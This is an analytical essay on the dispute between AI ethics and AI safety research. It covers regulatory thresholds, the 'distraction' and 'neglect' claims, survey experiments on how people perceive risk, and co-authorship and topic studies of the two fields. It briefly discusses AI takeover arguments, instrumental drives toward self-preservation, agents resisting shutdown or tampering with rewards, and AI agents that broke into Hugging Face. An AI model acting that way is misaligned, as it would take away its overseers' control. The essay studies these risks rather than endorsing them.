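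Lawmakers can make a threshold more precise by setting different levels for different kinds of model. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the figure to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. With separate thresholds, lawmakers in effect judge models by the harm they could do, and don't have to decide whether a model is general.

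Lawmakers could also regulate the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such a rule could cover a company whose systems are narrow but very good at AI research, without having to define AGI. However, it would require a more reliable measure of AI's share of the research than Anthropic's self-rated 26%.

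## The dispute over present harms and long-term risks

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often struggle to agree on what deserves attention. Some safety researchers say that ethics research does not look ahead to more capable systems (the neglect claim), while some ethics researchers say that talk of superintelligence and extinction takes attention and money away from present harms (the distraction claim). Policy is sometimes easier to agree on. For example, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute both wanted the EU to regulate the developers of general models.

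### The charge against AI ethics

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, makes the case against AI ethics in detail. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, starts from an argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover:

1. People could build a machine far superior to humans at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world.
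2. They could do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its developers take great care, the machine may have goals very different from ours and put them above human welfare.

For the first premise, Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude local search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. For the third, he relies on two ideas that Bostrom helped develop: almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and gather resources. If these premises are even plausible, people who study the social consequences of AI should either take the risk seriously or explain what is wrong with the argument. Häggström says that ethicists who oppose talk of existential risk rarely explain why, and he finds the explanations they do give unsound. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called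 the risk a "ghost story", and Melanie Mitchell, who called it "just science fiction" in a 2023 debate.

This is a charge of dismissal, which is more serious than neglect. A researcher who never writes about extinction may have another speciality, and there is nothing wrong with that. But someone who tells others to stop discussing extinction is taking a position on whether the risk is real, and needs an argument for it.

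Häggström's evidence is limited to well-known people speaking in debates and interviews. Counting papers would be a better test of what the whole field studies. He also suggests psychological reasons for the dismissals, such as the habit of opening a talk with a joke about the *Terminator* films, but he admits these are speculative. An ethicist could easily speculate in the same way about safety researchers.

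He found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from ethicists, though he had expected them from both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, on the other side of the dispute, has said that digital intelligence replacing humans is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that those "need to be confronted urgently".

Häggström also wants people to stop calling these risks "long-term". In 2020, the most detailed forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. But if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the danger could come within a few years.

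### Three versions of the distraction claim

The most radical version rejects AGI as a goal. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) trace the pursuit of AGI to the movements named in the title's acronym, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that AGI developers harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

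The historical argument has little bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, but researchers now use correlation to detect racial bias. The argument for building AI for defined tasks is much stronger. Testers can list the ways software for reading X-rays might fail and check each one, but nobody can write a complete list for a system meant to do everything. Many safety researchers would agree. This is a reason not to build AGI, but it doesn't justify dismissing worries about it.

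*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the computer scientist Blake Richards and three colleagues, makes a more moderate case. One of the colleagues, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, believes that AGI arrived in 2023. They were responding to a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and funders have limited time and money, so making extinction a priority would leave less for work on surveillance, disinformation and jobs. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they expect some of it, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI, to bring immediate benefits.

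They also argue that work on extinction may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way round. Their reason is that a hostile superintelligence would have to pass several "checkpoints" before it could do without people. Mines, chip factories and power stations would all have to run themselves, or someone would have to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. In their view, people would see this coming and could intervene, and dealing with today's manipulation and military misuse would already close off the routes to extinction.

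The asymmetry doesn't hold in general. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of models might help to prevent uncontrollable AI but could also protect monopolies. Conversely, a developer who publishes a powerful model to weaken a monopoly also gives it to people who will remove its safeguards. The checkpoints are also easier to see in heavy industry than in software, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not depend on heavy industry such as automated mines.

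AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, takes a third view. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that AI has long-term risks but rejects organising policy around AGI. It objects that forecasts of AGI treat its arrival as a given, when citizens should be able to choose whether to promote or avoid it. The paper also objects to longtermism, which it defines as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. By that reasoning, if extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any wrong done to people now, including violations of human rights.

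This is a good argument against deciding everything by one calculation, but the case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but he thinks it simpler to point out that AI might kill people who are already alive. Not everyone who fears superintelligence thinks it is inevitable, either; Sanders and Casar, for example, want to ban it.

Loi and colleagues add that concern about the far future suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. But a pause on training large models would threaten those profits far more than a bias audit would. Companies can also use the distraction claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, as saying that current problems deserve our full attention.

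### Splitting "near-term" and "long-term" into four dimensions

Much of the quarrel assumes that every topic is either near-term or long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that people use these words for four different things:

- Capabilities: whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
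- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether the researcher considers effects of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Each dimension is a spectrum. "Long-term" can refer to capabilities or to impacts, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives for choosing a topic. An issue can be long-term in its impacts but not in the capabilities it involves. For example, face recognition that a city installs today is current technology, but it may change what people feel free to do in public for decades.

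Four familiar topics would fall roughly as follows:

| Topic | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased face recognition | current | immediate, though unequal treatment can last | high | severe for the people affected, rarely a threat to a whole society |
| Job loss | current for some jobs, much more advanced for most | from now to decades ahead | moderate for particular jobs, low for the whole economy | from one occupation to most workers |
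| Concentration of power | current or more advanced | years to generations | moderate for the present trend, low for the outcome | very high if it becomes permanent |
| Loss of control | mostly more advanced | unknown, possibly within a few years | low | extinction at worst |

Only face recognition and loss of control are close to the stereotypes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that commercial face recognition systems that identify gender misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Loss of control has no comparable measurement. Job loss and concentration of power span most of the table, so a researcher can work on either without belonging to either camp.

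Whether AI ethics neglects long-term risks depends on which dimension is meant. The claim that it neglects extreme risks is largely wrong, because AlgorithmWatch and Gebru and Torres both treat concentration of power, which could affect everyone, as a central concern. The claim that it neglects long-term impacts is partly right, but it applies to both fields. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the whole research community was neglecting the lasting effects of current systems, for example on inequality and norms of privacy. They also saw a gap in the "medium term", five to ten years ahead, a period that began in 2025.

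The claim is stronger when it concerns capabilities and certainty. Researchers who study deployed systems because the evidence about them is good will leave out systems that don't exist yet. The defensible claim is therefore that ethics research gives little attention to speculative dangers from systems much more capable than today's, above all loss of control. This is narrower than a charge of general lack of foresight, and it is a criticism only if work on these dangers should start now and nobody else is doing enough of it.

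The split also helps show what people disagree about. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides disagreed about whether work on the problem in 2016 was important and likely to succeed, which a survey about when superhuman AI would arrive could not settle.

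Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. A person who thinks we owe most to the worst-off has a reason to work on unfair algorithms, however likely extinction is. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sums up the contrast by describing alignment as a problem of control in AI safety and a problem of justice in AI ethics.

### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

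According to the distraction claim, people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States; the second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom; and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

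In each study, some participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

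The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are P values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them upwards because testing many hypotheses makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
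|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability for existential harm, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
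| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

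The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, whose P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Study 3 did not reproduce this drop, although it had 1,800 more participants. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% range for the effect of about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as 0.42 but not a small one. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it can't rule out that British readers reacted differently.

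Participants in Study 3 gave existential and immediate risks about the same potential impact, which also suggests caution about the impact ratings. If they had been thinking of human extinction, they should surely have rated it far above biased decisions or lost jobs.

An earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), which Häggström describes, found that people who had read about AI safety concerns gave more support to addressing problems in AI ethics. Warnings of extinction may also have less influence than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

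### Research money and lawmakers' time

After Hoes and Gilardi's experiments appeared in PNAS, the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* declared that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured concern. A person can be highly concerned about every risk at once, but foundations have limited money and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about those limits.

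But limited resources can grow. Suppose a parliament holds 20 hearings a year on AI, 15 of them on present harms. If fear of extinction leads it to hold five more hearings on extreme risks and the total stays at 20, the number on present harms falls to 10. If the same fear makes AI a bigger subject and the total rises to 40, the number on present harms could rise to 25. Häggström makes the same point in general terms and concludes that only evidence can show which effect is larger.

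Swoboda and colleagues, who include Carina Prunkl, argue that this evidence would have to show that the supposed change happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it made present harms harder to address. The critics have said, for example, that such talk increases investment in AI. Private funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better, and the extra money could have supported work on both kinds of harm. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

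AlgorithmWatch's best evidence on money is that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That is a large sum for a small research field, but it doesn't show that alignment research took money away from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy also funded global health and farm animal welfare, so without its AI programme the money might have gone to malaria nets rather than research on biased algorithms. A better test would be to follow the budgets of ethics groups over several years and ask their former funders where the money went.

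Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI. So the foundation had access to an important office, but extinction risk doesn't seem to have dominated the forums. One of the nine was on safeguarding against AI risks, while others dealt with the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright.

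The laws passed so far also count against a large diversion from present harms. In 2025 the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in November 2026. The EU's duties for the largest models cover both bias and chemical weapons. This record doesn't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed stronger laws on present harms, or lost interest in AI altogether.

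According to Häggström, Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of attention and resources after GPT-4's release and two open letters had put existential risk in the news. AI ethics appeared to gain substantially more of both during the rest of 2023. Häggström acknowledges that ChatGPT's popularity could have caused the increase, so the study mainly shows that the predicted decline did not happen.

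### Should uncertain risks count for less?

Even if attention to existential risk uses up scarce resources, that is a mistake only if the risk deserves fewer of them. Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Multiplying any probability above zero by an infinite harm gives an infinite result, so this reasoning would justify almost anything.

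The comparison works against arguments that use infinite or astronomically large stakes, but finite stakes are enough to make AI risk important. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, without counting future generations. The decision therefore depends on the probability. At one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is 800,000 lives, fewer than the number of people who die on the roads each year.

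That probability is very uncertain. AlgorithmWatch objects that such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they lack the authority of an observed frequency. In AI Impacts' last two surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by more than 50 years, so answers about extinction may also depend heavily on the wording of the question. But this uncertainty doesn't mean the probability is low, and a government that ignores the risk is in effect treating the probability as close to zero.

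*Nature* published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study AI risk, but it doesn't establish how much to spend.

Spending should also depend on whether the work would help. Suppose a billion dollars of research cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.99%. It would save an expected 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, which would be an excellent use of money. If the research changed nothing, the size of the risk would be irrelevant. The AI researcher Andrew Ng made this objection when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can study some of the feared behaviour in present models. AI ethics faces the similar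 objection that its recommendations are hard to put into practice, which *Mind the Gap!* calls the "scoping argument".

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, includes an argument for waiting. If the danger is centuries away, nothing we do now is likely to affect it, and future people will know more. Most forecasts place AGI between 2027 and the middle of the century, so many people who might make this argument can no longer assume the danger is that distant.

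Richards and colleagues offer asteroids as a precedent. A large impact could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing one because it is so unlikely. But astronomers know it is unlikely because governments paid them to find the large asteroids near Earth and calculate their orbits. The precedent supports paying for research into a risk before deciding it is small.

Discounting the risk of an AI catastrophe does not necessarily benefit AI ethics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that it also strengthens the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change. Someone who ranks causes by well-established harm to the largest number of people might put all three above biased algorithms.

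### Can present harms build up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to bring the two sides together by distinguishing two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently cripples it, as when a superintelligence with the wrong goal seizes the world's resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

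She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to attack, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

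The scenario clearly shows how the harms could reinforce one another. For example, unemployment makes propaganda more effective, and distrust makes a blackout harder to manage. The scenario is less convincing on why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That supports the idea that a collapse could be global, but the world recovered from COVID-19, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and information. Her scenario also starts with an enormous trigger, although under her hypothesis a modest one should be enough.

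If the hypothesis is right, the claim that AI ethics neglects long-term risks is somewhat weaker, because research on surveillance or disinformation is also research on existential risk. But Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and it is hard to see how biased face recognition alone would help to bring down civilisation. Such bias would be wrong even if it posed no existential risk, and AlgorithmWatch would presumably object to valuing people's rights only as a means of preventing collapse.

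AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain, in which human rights violations lead to democratic erosion, then to a failure of coordination, and finally to an "inability to address existential threats". It presents this chain as about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But the last step requires a separate threat that society can no longer address, and misaligned AI could be that threat. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company builds a dangerous system, and that healthy institutions would fail to contain it one time in five. The risk is then 2%. If weakened institutions would fail three times in five, the risk is 6%. Halving the chance that a company builds the system would lower that 6% to 3%, repairing the institutions would lower it to 2%, and doing both would lower it to 1%.

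On this view, the two fields deal with different parts of the same risk, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate than a shared dislike of AI companies does. A funder still couldn't use this view to decide how to divide a budget between them. Kasirzadeh argues that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but she gives no probability for either. She proposes central oversight of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that would watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Those bodies would need to know when accumulated damage was approaching a dangerous threshold. She leaves open how to set the thresholds and how to calculate the combined effect of many small risks.

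## Counting what AI ethics and AI safety papers study

Häggström based his charge that AI ethics neglects long-term risks on what well-known people had said in debates and interviews. Other researchers have since counted thousands of papers from AI ethics and AI safety, and found two groups who mostly write about different problems and rarely discuss each other's work. But they did not record whether each paper considers systems more capable than those of its time, which is what the charge is about.

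### Sorting 102,329 papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of these conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because these have not been peer reviewed.

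The researchers drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords had caught most of the relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, with false-positive rates of 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. So they used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each remaining paper by whether its title and abstract were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

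Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, while one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the two people's agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it should be lower than the plain rate, but 111 out of 120 is exactly 0.925, so they evidently reported the plain rate. The agreement is still high, but less impressive than a kappa of 0.925 would be.

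They labeled the papers using the same keywords. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number it matches from both lists. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means safety only, 0 means ethics only, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

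| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

These labels depend heavily on vocabulary. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining why loans were refused could count as safety research because of that one word. "Jailbreaking", or getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, is also on the list, although it is a problem with current systems. A paper labelled as safety research is therefore not necessarily about more capable AI.

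### How often do the two groups work together?

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are within the same group. They define a same-group link as one between two safety authors or two ethics authors, but the definition doesn't specify how to count links that involve mixed authors, who are 51% of the network.

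The other figures they report provide a way to check. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% lead to another safety author, and the corresponding rate for ethics authors is 68.2%. Suppose that there are only these two groups and that 100 links run between them. Those 100 links are then 26.5% of all links involving safety authors, so there must be about 277 links between safety authors. The same reasoning gives about 214 links between ethics authors. The overall rate is then:

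(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This is exactly the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces, to within rounding, the overall rates reported after removing the best-connected authors. If the total had included links to a separate mixed group, the overall rate would have been lower than 83.1%, so the calculation used only two groups.

Roytburg and Miller most likely got two groups by assigning each author to the side that supplied more of that author's keywords, although they don't describe this step. Dropping the mixed authors would also have left two groups, but that doesn't fit their definitions. Every paper by an ethics-only author matches an ethics keyword and no paper by a safety-only author does, so an ethics-only author and a safety-only author can never have written a paper together. Without the mixed authors, the same-group rate would therefore have been 100%.

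If so, the 83.1% means that most collaborations are between people who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller make a much stronger claim, that four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Their own table suggests more overlap, since half of the authors in the network have used both vocabularies. (A single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, though, so the table may exaggerate the overlap.)

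They also tested whether the separation could be due to chance by comparing the real network with two kinds of random network, generating 1,000 of each. The first kind kept the links and shuffled the group labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of co-authors and rewired the links at random. With two groups of similar size, about half of the links should fall within a group by chance. The real network's share was significantly higher than in either kind of random network.

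Neither comparison removes a similarity built into the labels. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two people have each written two papers, including one together, the shared paper is half of the evidence for each label. Their labels would tend to match even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers that the other didn't work on.

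Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. They found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. People with many co-authors connect any two groups in a network like this, so nearly all of the concentration is unrelated to ethics and safety. The abstract attributes these connections to 5% of papers, even in the version published in July 2026, but the results are for authors.

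Their figures on distance are better evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

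### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what 3,555 papers study, which co-authorship doesn't show. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of AIES and FAccT, the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from their own earlier review, 35 laboratories and research groups, and some individual researchers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints.

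The researchers listed risks and remedies for each field. One researcher then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories, once from its own field's lists and once from both fields' lists combined. Using the combined lists, this researcher found, for example, ethics papers about risks from the safety list. The researchers did not compare these annotations with anyone else's independent judgement.

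The two fields share several problems, although they usually approach them differently:

| Shared problem | What ethics papers tend to ask | What safety papers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Can the people affected understand the explanation and act on it? | Which mechanisms inside the model produce its behaviour? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they reveal poor performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
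| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undocumented training data | Where did the data come from, and is it legal to use? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it generalise? |
| Data that changes over time | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does the system's performance get worse? |

Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics papers discuss racial disparity, facial recognition and the lack of ways to challenge an automated decision, and propose involving affected people in design. Safety papers discuss hidden backdoors in models, agents that explore dangerous actions, and catastrophic risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that only safety papers discuss what the world would be like after AGI.

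This last finding is the closest either study comes to evidence for the neglect claim. It is consistent with the absence of AGI and loss of control from the 60 categories of risk for ethics papers. But an ethics paper can discuss more capable systems without describing life after AGI. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on the meanings of "long-term" is an example. It appeared at AIES, so it is one of the 1,775 ethics papers.

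Most of the safety categories do not concern superintelligence either. The annotations include 282 for suboptimal modelling choices and 140 for inputs unlike the training data, but only 37 for AI systems that improve themselves and 34 for agents that resist being shut down.

### How much safety research is about present systems?

The earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a similar emphasis. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers, then screened nearly 2,800 results and kept 383.

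They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group is about problems caused by noise and outliers, for example in image classifiers that fail because some training labels are wrong. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with others on problems such as agents that tamper with their own rewards.

The method probably exaggerates how much safety research concerns present systems. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering, so the search would have picked up reliability research by people who may not think of themselves as AI safety researchers. It also missed most preprints and all posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many people concerned about superintelligence publish. Even so, the review shows that plenty of research on making AI safe is about ordinary failures of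 current software. A low share of forward-looking papers in ethics would therefore mean little unless compared with the share in safety.

### Four ways of treating the other field

In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined how papers in each field treat the other. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and score each from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the two fields. "Integration" is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and scores of 3 and 4 as high.

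| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of the papers in the first row. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone who writes about testing rankings for fairness may have no reason to discuss the control of advanced AI, just as most papers on heart disease don't mention cancer. In all, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

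The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their kappa with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores when they were convinced. This raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62, but these are not an independent check. Small errors could also matter a great deal, because the three modes other than disengaged have only 163 papers between them. If 3% of the papers in the disengaged group were there by mistake, about 100 papers would be missing from the other three.

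The fourth row is relevant to Häggström's charge that ethicists dismiss existential risk. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are from ethics, including one that calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". But those 26 are only about 1.5% of the ethics collection, so the public dismissals Häggström quotes are not typical of what the field publishes at its main conferences. Researchers may be blunter on social media.

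Papers that engage with the other field often discuss values. About 31% of these bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A typical example starts from a safety method for teaching a model human preferences and discusses whose preferences the model should learn. No bridging paper deals with making models robust against attacks or unusual inputs, but 20% of the disengaged papers do. The two researchers see an opportunity for bridging work on robustness, because a safeguard developed in one field can cause a problem that the other field studies. For example, some methods that reduce toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups.

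The table assumes that there are two fields to compare. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that a simple split between ethics and safety does not accurately describe the debate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept the split for convenience and exclude "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research. Leaving out this overlapping research probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

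### How to test the neglect claim directly

None of these measures shows whether researchers are considering future systems. The co-authorship network would show no link to safety if an ethicist wrote alone about how to share the benefits of AGI, but it would show one if she and a safety researcher wrote about bias in a current chatbot. A paper on who should be liable for the actions of agents much more capable than today's would count as disengaged if it never discussed AI safety research.

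A direct test would count the ethics papers that look ahead. It needs a rule that two people can apply in the same way, such as this one: a paper looks ahead if at least one of its main arguments, results or recommendations concerns AI systems substantially more capable than any that existed when its authors wrote it. Some invented cases show how the rule would work:

| Paper | Looks ahead? | Reason |
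|---|---|---|
| Predicts that today's face recognition will change behaviour in public for decades | no | the effects are long-term, but the technology is current |
| Remarks in its introduction that fairness will matter more as AI improves | no | this is not a main argument |
| Argues that nobody should build AGI | yes | its main argument is about more capable systems |
| Discusses, in 2018, machines that can converse fluently on any subject | yes | no such system existed in 2018 |
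| Tests a current model in order to learn how later ones may deceive people | yes | its main purpose is to learn about more capable systems |

The rule covers only what Prunkl and Whittlestone call capabilities. Coders could record long-term impacts separately. They should also record whether a paper treats the dangers of advanced AI as serious, argues against them, or dismisses them without argument. Gebru and Torres's paper, for example, would count as looking ahead because they discuss AGI at length, even though they reject it as a goal.

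Researchers could sensibly draw a random sample of 200 papers from the 1,775 from AIES and FAccT. Two coders would read each paper in full, because remarks about the future often appear only in the discussion at the end. They would work independently, without seeing the authors' names, and calculate how often they agreed before settling their disagreements.

The plain rate of agreement would be misleading here, because few papers are likely to look ahead. Suppose each coder marks 12 of the 200 papers as looking ahead, but they never choose the same one. They still agree on the other 176 papers, or 88%. Kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that. If 8 of their 12 choices are the same, the plain rate rises to 96% and kappa to a respectable 0.65 or so.

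Suppose that, after settling their disagreements, the coders find that 12 of the 200 papers look ahead, or 6%. A different random sample would give a somewhat different share, so they should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one. With p as the share, n as the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 6.83%

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 3.36%

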